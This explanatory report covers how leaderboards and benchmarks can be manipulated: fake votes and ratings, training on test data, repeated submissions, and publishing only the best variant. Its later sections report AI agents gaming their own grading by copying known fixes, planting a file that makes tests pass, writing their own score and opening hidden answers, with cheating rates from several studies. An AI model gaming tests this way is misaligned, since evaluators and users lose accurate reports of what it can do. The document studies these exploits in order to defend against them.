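Bot protection adds a cost that the table leaves out. If it forces the attacker to hire people, and each interaction costs $0.05 in wages, moving from second to first costs another $2,250 and moving from fifth to first costs another $10,300. The wage figure comes from Selvam and colleagues, who allow ten seconds per rating, though waiting for two chatbots to answer would probably take longer.

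An attack may still be profitable under the stricter account limits. In the earlier invented example, a higher rank was worth $100,000 to a developer. If an attack costs $13,940 and carries no penalty, it is profitable on average unless the operator catches about 86% of attempts in time to prevent the gain.

### Fact-checking notes and ratings of AI agents

X's Community Notes lets users attach corrections to misleading posts. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree both rate it helpful. Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on the system at X, studied how cheaply a group could fake such agreement. The system models user $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

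$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n,$$

where $\mu$ is the average rating, $i_u$ is the user's general tendency to approve, and $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the user and the note on a scale that typically corresponds to political orientation. The last term absorbs support from like-minded users. What remains is $i_n$, and the note appears if this exceeds about 0.40. Many votes from one side therefore achieve little, but a few accounts that appear to hold different views can be enough.

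In simulations on real data, fewer than ten added ratings could push up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the threshold. Ten accounts at $3 each and ten ratings at $0.05 each would cost $30.50 for one note. That excludes the 100 ratings each simulated account made to build a history that set it apart from the others. These histories would add $50 for ten accounts, though an attacker could reuse the accounts on several notes. The estimate also doesn't account for X's other safeguards, such as its checks for groups of accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes.

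Ratings of AI agents on public blockchains are cheaper to manipulate by a factor of thousands. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied ERC-8004, a protocol that lets agents look up one another's ratings before doing business. Any account can rate an agent unless it belongs to the agent's owner or operator, and the reviewer needn't have used the agent. If an agent has $n$ ratings with a mean of $a$, raising the mean to $t$ with ratings of at most $v$ takes

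$$k = \left\lceil n\,\frac{t-a}{v-t} \right\rceil$$

false ratings. An agent with three ratings averaging 87 needs only one rating of 100 to pass 90. One rating was also enough for the median agent on each of the three blockchains in the study. (The protocol doesn't actually cap ratings at 100, so a single extreme value can move any mean, though it would have little effect on a median.)

The attack therefore costs one transaction fee, with a median of $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. The median agent on Base had received $0.70 in payments, 259 times the fee. Those payments are only a rough measure of what an attacker could gain, but without a penalty, a false rating covers its fee if it increases the attacker's profit by 0.4% of that $0.70.

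Many people appear to have already taken advantage of this. Xiong and colleagues flagged 90.6% of reviewers on Base because their accounts had received their first funds from the same source as other reviewers' accounts. Without the flagged reviewers' ratings, 86.8% of rated agents on Base had none left. Shared funding isn't proof of manipulation, since an exchange may pay many unrelated customers from one account. The researchers also found repeated scores and templates in the largest groups, and these repetitions are better evidence of automated rating.

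### What the defences cost honest users

| Defence | What becomes more expensive for the attacker | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Login through a phone number, email or social media account | Each account | Less anonymity, which may change how people vote |
| Limit on interactions | The attack as a whole, because it needs more accounts | Active volunteers reach the limit |
| CAPTCHA or other bot protection | Each interaction or vote, depending on where it applies | More effort, and probably fewer votes |
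| Ignoring repeated prompts | Each interaction | Votes on common questions are lost |
| Statistical tests of each voter | Accounts, because the attacker loses some | Some people with unusual preferences lose their votes |
| Discarding improbable votes | Each successful vote | Genuine upsets are lost |
| Requiring proof of payment before a rating | Each rating | People who used a free service can't rate it |
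| Counting only randomly invited raters | Each vote, because it needs more accounts | Volunteers' ratings count for less |

Huang and colleagues compared each voter's choices with those of ordinary users and flagged voters whose choices had less than a 1% chance of coming from an honest user. The test caught attackers who voted at random when the target model was absent, but missed those who followed the public ranking in those battles. Publishing slightly altered ratings made these attackers detectable too, but it also made the public leaderboard less accurate. If the operator tested all 477,322 users in the historical data, a 1% threshold would also flag about 4,800 honest people.

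Discarding improbable votes has a similar problem. Min and colleagues removed votes against any model with more than a 70% chance of winning, which cut the gain from the all-battles attack from about 10 places to 6 or 7. But when a model has a 71% chance of winning, 29% of honest votes go against it. The filter removes all of them, so the remaining votes exaggerate the lead of models that are already ahead.

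Random invitations burden honest users less. If the system invites only 1% of accounts to rate a given note, an attacker needs about 100 accounts for each vote, which raises the cost of the ten-vote attack from about $30 to $3,000. X has adopted a version of this defence. Everyone can still rate any note, but the system calculates a second score from ratings it solicited and withholds the note if the two scores differ too much.

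Arena's random pairing has a similar effect, since only one battle in 65 included a given model in the simulations. But random pairing multiplies the number of interactions an attacker needs, which cost almost nothing without other defences, while X's sampling multiplies the number of accounts, at $3 each. Arena could strengthen this defence by limiting the total interactions per account, so that attackers would need more accounts. The attack on all battles would still avoid much of that cost.

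## Estimating what a developer must do to inflate a benchmark rank

A developer can raise a model's rank without buying a single vote. It can train the model on the test data, use repeated submissions to learn about hidden answers, or test many variants and report only the best. (A model that tampers with the code grading it needs none of these.)

### Training on the test data

Most benchmarks combine several datasets into one ranking, and the aggregation rule determines how many of them a developer must train on to reach first place. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats each dataset as a voter and each model as a candidate. Training on a dataset is like bribing one voter to move one candidate up without reordering the others, which election theorists call shift bribery. In the paper's version, moving a model up takes the same effort however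 far it moves, so a developer who trains on a dataset may as well take first place on it.

Suppose a benchmark has five datasets. The target model scores 0.60 on each, and its only rival scores 0.70 on each. Training on a dataset raises the target's score there to 1.00 and changes nothing else.

- Under the mean, one dataset brings the target's average to 0.68, which is still too low. Two bring it to 0.76, so two are enough.
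- Under the median, three of the five scores must reach 0.70, so the developer needs three datasets.
- Under pairwise majority, the target must match or beat the rival on at least half of the datasets, which again means three.

For the mean, the answer is the smallest $k$ for which

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} G_{(i)} \ge m\,\Delta,$$

where $m$ is the number of datasets, $\Delta$ is the target's deficit in average score and $G_{(1)}, G_{(2)}, \dots$ are the possible gains, largest first. The example needs $0.4k \ge 0.5$. The mean isn't always the easiest rule to manipulate. Against a rival at 0.90 it would take four datasets, while the median would still take three.

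A fourth rule, mean win rate, takes the share of models that a model matches or beats on each dataset and averages these shares. With a single rival, the developer again has to train on three datasets, but with many models the number can be far higher. Suppose there are 24 tasks, and on each the leader matches or beats 95% of the models and the target 50%. The target leads by 5 points on each task where it takes first place but stays 45 points behind on every other task, so the developer has to train on 22 of the 24 to overtake the leader.

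Gordienko and colleagues calculated the minimum for every model on two real benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. MMLU tests 57 academic subjects, and the results for its 22 models came from HELM, Stanford's evaluation suite. BIG-Bench Hard has 24 reasoning tasks, with results for 4,507 models.

| Aggregation rule | MMLU, median model | BIG-Bench Hard, median model | Models needing five datasets or fewer, MMLU | Same, BIG-Bench Hard |
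|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) | 14% | 0.98% |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) | 9% | 1.04% |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) | 5% | 0.33% |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) | 5% | 0.49% |

Mean win rate is clearly the hardest rule to manipulate for a typical model. But a typical model is far from first place, and its developer has less to gain than one whose model is already close. On BIG-Bench Hard, slightly fewer models could reach the top with five tasks under pairwise majority than under mean win rate. On MMLU, 5% of models could reach the top with five subjects under either rule, which is one model out of 22. That model must be the existing leader, which needs no training, so no rival could overtake it, whereas two rivals could if models were ranked by mean score.

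Under mean win rate, adding a model to the leaderboard can make two others swap places. HELM used mean win rate at first, then switched to mean scores in a 2025 version, partly for this reason.

### Why computational hardness gives little protection

Gordienko and colleagues also proved that finding the cheapest set of datasets is NP-hard under mean win rate, just as finding the fewest label flips is. This matters little in practice because real benchmarks are small. BIG-Bench Hard has 24 tasks and about 17 million subsets, few enough for a computer to check them all. Standard solvers found the exact minimum on both benchmarks. When every dataset costs the same, a fast approximation algorithm finds a set no larger than one and a half times the minimum plus one.

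The number of datasets is also an odd measure of the developer's effort, because benchmark datasets are tiny next to the rest of a model's training data. Training on 22 of them takes little more computing time than training on 12, but it raises the risk of detection. If an auditor had an independent 5% chance of noticing each contaminated dataset, the risk would be 23% for five datasets, 49% for 13 and 68% for 22. In the earlier invented example, manipulation stopped being worthwhile at a detection rate of 32%, so it would still benefit a developer who needs five datasets but not one who needs 13 or 22.

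The calculation assumes that training produces perfect scores and does not harm performance on other tasks. In practice, contamination may raise a score only partway and make the model worse elsewhere, so the true minimum is often higher.

A developer can also train on the kind of task in a benchmark without using its questions. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, fine-tuned models on mixtures with different shares of Chatbot Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% raised the win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that Arena-Hard uses fixed questions and a judge model, so the experiment can't show how far the same training would move a model on the live leaderboard. The objection is fair, but the experiment is good evidence about fixed benchmarks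 whose questions resemble data a developer can obtain.

### Learning hidden answers from repeated scores

Machine learning competitions often publish the test questions but withhold the answers. A participant who can submit many times still learns something from each score and can use it to design later submissions. Statisticians call the result adaptive overfitting.

Suppose a test has $n$ yes-or-no questions with hidden answers, and a participant knows nothing about any of them. A random submission gets half right on average, with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. The participant makes $k$ random submissions and keeps those that score above half. By luck alone, the kept submissions score $0.4/\sqrt{n}$ above half on average.

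The participant then answers each question by majority vote among the $K$ kept submissions. On average, the number of correct votes exceeds half of $K$ by $0.4K/\sqrt{n}$, and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{K}/2$. Dividing the first by the second gives $0.8\sqrt{K/n}$, and while this ratio is small the majority is right with probability of about $\tfrac12 + 0.32\sqrt{K/n}$. About half of the submissions survive, so $K = k/2$ and the score is too high by roughly

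$$b \approx 0.225\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad k \approx 20\,n\,b^2.$$

A developer needs four times as many submissions to inflate a score by twice as much, and twice as many to get the same inflation on a test twice as long. Inflating a score by 5 points takes about 200 submissions on a test of 4,000 questions, but only about 25 on a test of 500.

Combining submissions raises the score much more than picking the best one. With 1,000 random submissions on 4,000 questions, the luckiest would score about 52.6% and the majority vote about 61%, though the majority vote would still be only 50% accurate on new questions.

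Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proved that this attack produces a bias that grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$. They also simulated it with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The public score rose far above the true accuracy, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed near 50%. The competition site Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places at the time, but this didn't help, because rounding makes little difference to the attack unless the steps are larger than about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.016 here.

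The formula describes a worst case for yes-or-no questions. A model that already answers 90% of them correctly has less to gain, and random guessing does not help with free-form answers.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder mechanism, reveals less about each submission's score. It compares the score with the participant's best so far. If the new score is better by more than a margin $\eta$, the site publishes it, rounded to a multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise the site repeats the old best score, and the participant learns only that the submission didn't clear the margin.

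This works because a score between 0 and 1 can improve by $\eta$ at most about $1/\eta$ times. With a margin of 0.05, a participant sees at most about 20 improvements however many submissions they make, and everything else the site returns is repetition. The number of different histories that a participant could see is therefore limited, and so is the number of submissions that they could design in response. With a suitable margin, the error in the published best score is at most of order

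$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

The error bound now depends on the number of submissions only through a logarithm. Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can guarantee an error smaller than order $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$, which leaves a gap between the upper and lower bounds.

The Ladder's guarantee is weak for tests of ordinary size. With 4,000 questions, 1,000 submissions and the best choice of margin, the full theorem limits the error to 22 points with 95% probability, while the attack on an ordinary leaderboard reaches only 11 points. The Ladder's benefit appears with many more submissions. After 1 million, its limit rises only to 26 points, but the attack on the ordinary leaderboard recovers practically all the answers.

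The better evidence for moderate numbers of submissions is experimental. Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets the margin automatically, publishing a score only if it beats the previous best by at least one standard error of the difference. They adapted the attack to this version, and the remaining bias was no larger than the best of $k$ random submissions would be expected to produce by luck.

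Blum and Hardt then used the Ladder to rescore a real Kaggle competition with 200 teams and 1,785 valid submissions. The rankings hardly changed, but the competition had shown little overfitting to begin with. Blum and Hardt suggest that participants who use the leaderboard only to check whether their latest attempt clearly beats their last are already behaving as the Ladder would force them to. An operator who sees no overfitting among such participants therefore can't conclude that the leaderboard would withstand an attack.

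A participant with several accounts gets several ladders. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the test size sufficient to keep the error within $\varepsilon$ grows roughly as $M\varepsilon^{-3}$, where $M$ is the number of accounts, so the sufficient size for ten accounts is about ten times that for one. Blum and Hardt propose running one ladder for each rank instead of one for each team, which removes the advantage of extra accounts.

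### Reporting the best of many variants

A developer doesn't have to learn anything from the scores to benefit from noise in them. If it tests $N$ equally good variants, each with a standard error of $\sigma$, and publishes only the highest score, the expected inflation is

$$\sigma e_N, \qquad e_N = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,N\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{N-1}\,dz,$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. The factor $e_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws, and it never exceeds $\sqrt{2\ln N}$. On a voting leaderboard, a model that wins 60% of its battles has a standard error of about 11 rating points after 1,000 votes, 6.5 after 3,000 and 2.5 after 20,000.

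| Variants tested | $e_N$ | Inflation, 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 20,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points | 1 point |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 | 8 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 | 4 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 | 5 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 15 | 6 |

With 27 variants and 3,000 votes on each, the developer gains about as much as it would from 140 false votes. Honest visitors cast all the votes on these variants, and a developer near the end of a training project usually has several candidate versions.

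Chatbot Arena let developers test private variants of their models and didn't require them to publish the scores of variants they abandoned. Singh and colleagues collected battles from January to March 2025 and identified 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for vision models.

The researchers also tested the effect directly by submitting two identical copies of a model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which develops the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard.

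LMArena replied that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. This is correct, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. But it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer exploits this noise by publishing the higher score.

LMArena's argument about the size of the effect was stronger. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a simulated gain of about 50 points from 20 variants in one place and about 100 points from ten in another. The two figures are hard to reconcile, and both depend on the assumed spread among the variants, which LMArena calls arbitrary. For noise alone to produce a 50-point gain from 20 variants, each variant's score would have to rest on only about 170 votes. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 15 in the table.

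Fresh votes also shrink the inflation. If a variant is selected on 3,000 votes and then collects 27,000 more, the first 3,000 make up a tenth of the total, and 13 points of inflation become 1.3. LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived, so a developer could have avoided the label by testing only ten.

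LMArena also argues that any substantial gain must come from real improvement, because testing helps developers find their best models. Variants do differ in quality. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points and the standard error is 6.5, the best of 27 scores about 24 points above the average variant. About 7 of those points are luck, and the other 17 are real only in the sense that voters prefer the variant.

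Llama 4 shows how much a variant tuned for voters can differ from the released model. According to *If the Benchmark Model Is Different, the Benchmark Is Lying* (2026), a commentary that relays reporting by TechCrunch, Meta attributed its leaderboard result in its own materials to an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model, "optimized for conversationality". Researchers who compared the two found that the leaderboard version wrote longer answers with more emojis than the model people could download. The score may have accurately measured the experimental version's appeal, but Meta released a different model. Under its September 2025 policy, LMArena admits only generally available models to the leaderboard.

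Some inflation remains even if every developer submits only one model, because the top model's score usually reflects luck as well as ability. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) calls this the winner's curse and estimates that halving this inflation takes about four times as many test tasks. It also recommends that developers claim a record only when their lead exceeds the expected inflation.

*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) examines a correction for developers who enter several models. Each developer ranks its own models, and the operator caps the score of a lower-ranked model at the score of any model ranked above it. Entering 27 identical copies therefore brings no advantage, because none can outscore the one ranked first. But when the models differ, an unlucky score for the best one also lowers the score of the next, which may give the developer a reason to misreport its ranking.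 The paper therefore considers letting votes override the developer's ranking once there are enough of them to settle the order.

Extra entries can also change a model's rank even if the developer doesn't select among scores. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, adding ten copies of whichever model most helped the target usually raised the target's rank by one to seven places, and in one case from 19th to fourth.

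### Public and hidden test items

Hiding the test items makes some of these strategies harder and leaves others almost untouched.

| Strategy | Public items and answers | Hidden items and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the test items | Open to every developer | Requires a leak |
| Training on similar tasks | Easy | Possible if the developer knows or guesses what the test covers |
| Learning from repeated scores | Unnecessary | Limited by the number of scored submissions |
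| Reporting the best variant | Unlimited private testing | Limited by the number of scored submissions |

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite a well-known sign of contamination in public items. GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none out of ten recent ones. (Newer problems might also have been harder, so this is suggestive.)

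Hidden questions leak more easily from AI tests than from school exams. To test a commercial model, an evaluator has to send the questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could record them. A single run may therefore expose a secret test, and an evaluator who suspects a leak has to replace the questions.

Secrecy also makes it harder to check the evaluator, because outsiders can't inspect the questions for errors or bias. A company that runs a private benchmark and sells services to the developers it ranks has a conflict of interest. Truong and colleagues recommend hiding the questions, answers and scoring thresholds, but publishing what the test is supposed to measure and evidence that it does. Their model is the SAT, the American college admissions exam, whose publisher keeps live questions confidential but documents the test's design and how well scores predict college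 grades. Hiding the questions guards against training on them, but developers can still learn from the published design which kinds of task to practise.

### Making real improvement the best response

Game theorists have begun to ask whether an evaluator can choose rules under which a developer gains most by improving its model. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, describe benchmarking as a Stackelberg game, in which the benchmark designer first commits to an evaluation protocol and developers then respond. The developers, whose models are of unknown quality, compete by spending resources on improvements that raise only their benchmark scores. A good protocol would lead to a stable outcome in which the ranking still follows the models' underlying quality.

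*Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, studies a different failure, in which the developer improves only what the benchmark measures. Suppose three skills matter equally, and the developer can choose any three skill levels whose squares add up to 1. If the evaluator announces a test of mathematics alone, the developer's best choice is 1 for mathematics and 0 for the others, which gives an average of 0.33. If the developer believes a secret test is equally likely to cover any one of the three, its best choice is 0.58 for each, which raises the average to 0.58.

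The second result doesn't require the evaluator to have tests for all three skills. It may have only the mathematics test, as long as the developer doesn't know that. Truong and colleagues prove that an evaluator who publishes a fixed set of tasks can't rule out a large loss on skills outside that set. If it instead draws one secret task at random, the loss from the developer's choice is at most

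$$4B \cdot \mathrm{TV}(\mu, \tilde\pi),$$

where $B$ is the largest difference that a change of model can make to any task score. TV is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1, between the tasks' real importance $\mu$ and the developer's beliefs $\tilde\pi$ about what the test may contain. Since the loss can't exceed $B$ in any case, the bound is informative only when this distance is below a quarter. The developer has to be well informed about which skills matter and poorly informed about which ones the evaluator can test.

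That second condition weakens with each round of evaluation. A score based on one task is very noisy, so an evaluator would rather average $k$ tasks per round, but the developer then sees $k$ more examples of what the evaluator tests each time. For a developer who starts with accurate beliefs about importance, the bound on the loss after $t$ rounds becomes $4B\,kt/(kt+|F|)$, where $|F|$ is the number of possible tasks. With 400 possible tasks and eight per round, the bound exceeds $B$ by round 17 and no longer guarantees anything.

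The evaluator can restore it by finding neglected skills and adding tasks for them faster than the developer learns the pattern. In simulations built from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the loss kept growing when the evaluator never updated its tasks, but peaked and then fell with regular updates. Results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and rarely updated them, which Truong and colleagues note is how many benchmarks operate. In practice, updating is slow. HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers elsewhere produced hundreds every year.

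The model also assumes a single developer who actually improves at whatever the evaluator measures. Randomly chosen secret tasks may therefore discourage narrow training, but a developer who has obtained the answers or publishes only its luckiest variant can still inflate its score. Work by Donahue and Raghavan, cited in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026), shows that when developers compete, ranking by ordinary win rate can push them towards similar models, while some weighted versions encourage them to specialise.

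## Testing whether a model can exploit the scoring code

A model can inflate its own benchmark score during the test, without help from its developer. Hamin and Edelman, of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), trace this risk to the tools that benchmarks give agents. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, running commands and reading the results. An agent can use the same tools to look up an answer or interfere with the grading.

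### How a score can rise without the work

SWE-bench Verified tests agents on 500 real software bugs. For each bug, the benchmark's program gives the agent a description and a container, an isolated environment holding the software. The agent edits the code and submits its changes. The program then applies the changes in a container, runs tests there and marks the task as solved if they pass. Other agent benchmarks compare a submitted answer with a stored one, inspect the files an agent leaves behind or have a model judge the work.

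Models can often look up the answers to a benchmark. The bugs in SWE-bench have already been fixed in newer versions of the code, and CAISI found agents looking up those versions. IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model, had a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the software's change history. Without those answers, its score would be about 61%.

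An agent may also be able to alter the grading. SWE-bench Verified restores the original test files before it runs the tests, but leaves other files that the agent has added. A nine-line file is enough to make every test show as passed. FrontierSWE, a benchmark of long coding tasks, reads each score from a file in the environment where the agent has just worked, so the agent can write the score itself.

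Some graders pass agents that have done no work. FieldWorkArena's grader checked only that the last message came from the agent, not what it contained. In OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computing, the correct response to some tasks is to declare them impossible, so an agent that immediately declares every task impossible passes 30 of 369.

### What the Berkeley exploits required

In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley published an audit of eight agent benchmarks. The team's exploit agent scored 100% on five of them, roughly 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld. The agent solved none of the tasks, according to Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*.

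The team's May paper covers ten benchmarks and reports near-perfect scores on nine. Each exploit had to run through the benchmark's official program and use an ordinary agent's tools, and it could not change the benchmark's code before the test began.

| Benchmark | What the exploit does | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Submits one nine-line file | Nearly all of 500 |
| NetArena (network management) | Gives the same response to every question in the largest group | 5,000 of 5,030 |
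| AgentBench (mixed tasks) | Submits one answer that the grader runs as code | 300 of 903 |
| MLE-bench (machine learning contests) | Rebuilds the hidden answers from public data | 74 of 75 |
| FrontierSWE | Makes four changes to the environment before grading | 17 of 17 |
| OSWorld | Runs code on the grading machine, or leaves files that resemble finished work | 369 of 369 |

Nearly all the cost of these exploits is in finding the flaw, and most cost almost nothing to use after that. The same nine lines of code work on one SWE-bench task or on all 500, so raising a score by 50 points costs about as much as raising it by 5. With false votes or training on test data, a larger increase costs more.

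The cost of manipulating a benchmark is hard to estimate from a failed search for exploits. The score achieved by exploiting OSWorld rose from 73% in the April audit to 100% in the May paper. Anyone who had treated 73% as the ceiling would have overestimated the benchmark's security.

### What automated scanning adds

The Berkeley team's scanner, BenchJack, uses a coding agent to search for flaws. The agent maps every point where a tested model's output reaches the grader, checks for eight kinds of flaw, and then writes an exploit and refines it to pass as many tasks as possible. BenchJack reported 219 flaws in the ten benchmarks. Most affect either one task or every task in a benchmark. Because a single flaw that affects every task can matter more than dozens that affect one each, the number of flaws is a poor guide to how hard a benchmark is to manipulate.

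BenchJack can read a benchmark's source code, while a model under test may see only its own container. BenchJack's exploits show what a model could do if it knew how the grader worked. A model that had to find a flaw during the test would probably need many more steps.

Scanning can also test repairs. Wang and colleagues had a second coding agent patch the flaws, which stopped almost all the original exploits. But when BenchJack scanned the patched benchmarks, it found new exploits, and only four patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. On those four benchmarks, three rounds of patching and rescanning reduced the share to below 10%, and to zero on OSWorld and WebArena, a benchmark of web navigation. SWE-bench Verified remained highly exploitable after its patch because the agent works in the same environment as the tests, and separating them requires a redesign.

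### Why a model's own search is cheap

A human attacker has to spend time or money searching for a way to exploit the scoring code. An agent under test can search with the tools and computing time that the evaluator provides, even if nobody intends it to cheat. The search is shortest when the agent can read the scoring function. Buntz cites a 2025 METR finding that models available at the time exploited the scoring in 100% of runs on certain tasks of this kind.

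Repeated attempts also make a successful exploit more likely. An agent that finds a working exploit in 1% of attempts will find about five in a single run through 500 tasks. Raising that rate from 1% to 100% in training requires only 4.6 nats of KL divergence.

Newer models also seem to be better at finding ways to cheat. *CheatBench* plants clues that lead to forbidden answers. It compared GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with three models from 2026 on the same examples. The older models found fewer clues and acted on fewer of those they found. In protein design, GPT-5 cheated in 5% of tasks and GPT-6 Astra in 70%. But in creative writing, GPT-5 cheated more often, in 95% of tasks compared with 35% for GPT-6 Astra.

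### Measured cheating rates

Each *CheatBench* task makes clear that the user expects honest work, for example by presenting it as a job interview. Finding a planted clue doesn't count as cheating, but opening the answer it leads to does, even if the agent reads only one line. In some tasks, a failed attempt to cheat also counts. The overall cheating rate, an average across ten categories, ranges from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7.

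These rates probably overstate how often the same agents would cheat on an ordinary benchmark, because honest work can't succeed in several of the tasks. The protein checker accepts only planted sequences, and the jigsaw puzzle checker rejects the true number of pieces, so an agent encounters the chance to cheat after repeated failure. Some categories also count acts that don't involve the grading or the answers, such as writing code in an interview that forbids it. A low rate shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities the researchers had planted.

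An agent's overall cheating rate poorly predicts how often it will cheat on a particular kind of task. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 62% of mathematical research tasks but in none of the tasks in five other categories. GPT-6 Sol has an overall rate of 72% but never cheated in software engineering tasks.

Small changes to the test also affect the results. Muse Spark 1.3's average, excluding sycophancy, rose from 42% to 97% when the researchers replaced its developer's agent software, which connects the model to its tools, with a general-purpose version. Telling GPT-6 Astra not to cheat lowered its rate from 47% to 3%, but the same instruction lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate only from 75% to 59%. In a separate chess test that left unclear whether outside help was allowed, GPT-6 Astra consulted a chess program in 90% of games when the prompt asked it to beat the best chess software, and in 15%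 when the prompt mentioned only "other players".

Gray Swan, an AI security company, measures reward hacking with 25 of its own scenarios. Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site, reports rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The site defines reward hacking broadly, as seeking a higher score instead of the task's actual goal, so it is unclear whether opening an answer file without using it would count.

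| Model | *CheatBench* | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 50.9% |

Both tests rank Claude Opus 5.5 well ahead of the other two models, but their results differ on which of those two cheats more. The tasks are different, and the definitions and agent software may be too, so a model with 4% on one test hasn't necessarily behaved better than one with 11% on the other.

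The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for rule-breaking in cybersecurity tests that were designed to measure ability and had no planted temptations. It had a language model review the transcripts and flag any action that broke the rules or went outside the task's scope. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates for five models, from 7.8% of 475 runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because the reviewing model may miss cases.

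To measure displacement, an evaluator needs the share of successes that came from cheating. None of these rates measures it, because a failed attempt leaves the score unchanged. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites an audit which found that 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%) on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, came from cheating. If the models would have failed all 16 without cheating, a reported score of 50% should have been about 48%.

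### How cheating moved one estimate from 11 hours to 270

A few cheated runs can change a result much more when the result depends on the hardest tasks. METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher cheating rate than for any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

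| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

An invented example shows why the estimates differ so much. A model passes nine of ten 4-hour tasks. On ten 16-hour tasks, it passes four without cheating, passes four by cheating and fails two. Its success rate on the 16-hour tasks is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the evaluator discards the runs with cheating and 80% if cheating counts as success. A straight line through the 4-hour and 16-hour success rates, with task length on a logarithmic scale, falls to 50% at 12 hours in the first case, 43 hours in the second and about 1,000 hours in the third. The last two figures are extrapolations beyond the longest task.

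If 11.3 hours were GPT-5.6 Sol's true horizon, counting its cheating as success would displace the estimate by more than 250 hours. But a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it, so 11.3 hours may be too low. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. From other benchmark results and the long-term trend, it judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. (OpenAI supplied some of those results and had to approve METR's post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.)

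### A check before release

An operator can look for these problems before publishing a benchmark. The simplest test is to run an agent that submits an empty response to every task. Under the checklist by Wang and colleagues, any score above zero counts as a flaw in the grading. Running an agent that declares every task impossible is also useful, since it would have revealed the 30 OSWorld tasks that an agent can pass that way.

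The next step is to tell a capable agent to get the highest score it can without doing the tasks, once with the grading code and once with only what a tested model would see. If the agent succeeds only with the code, a tested model would have to find the flaw for itself, which makes the exploit harder but doesn't rule it out. Both runs need a machine that holds nothing valuable, because the flaw in AgentBench would have let an agent take control of the computer running the benchmark. After each repair, the agent should search again from the beginning, since blocking the old exploit often leaves others open.

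The third step is to run the models that the benchmark will rank and read their transcripts. CAISI reviewed transcripts and found four Cybench solutions from the internet, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. Successful runs matter most because only they can inflate the score. If 3.4% of successful runs involve cheating, a random sample of 87 has a 95% chance of including at least one that does.

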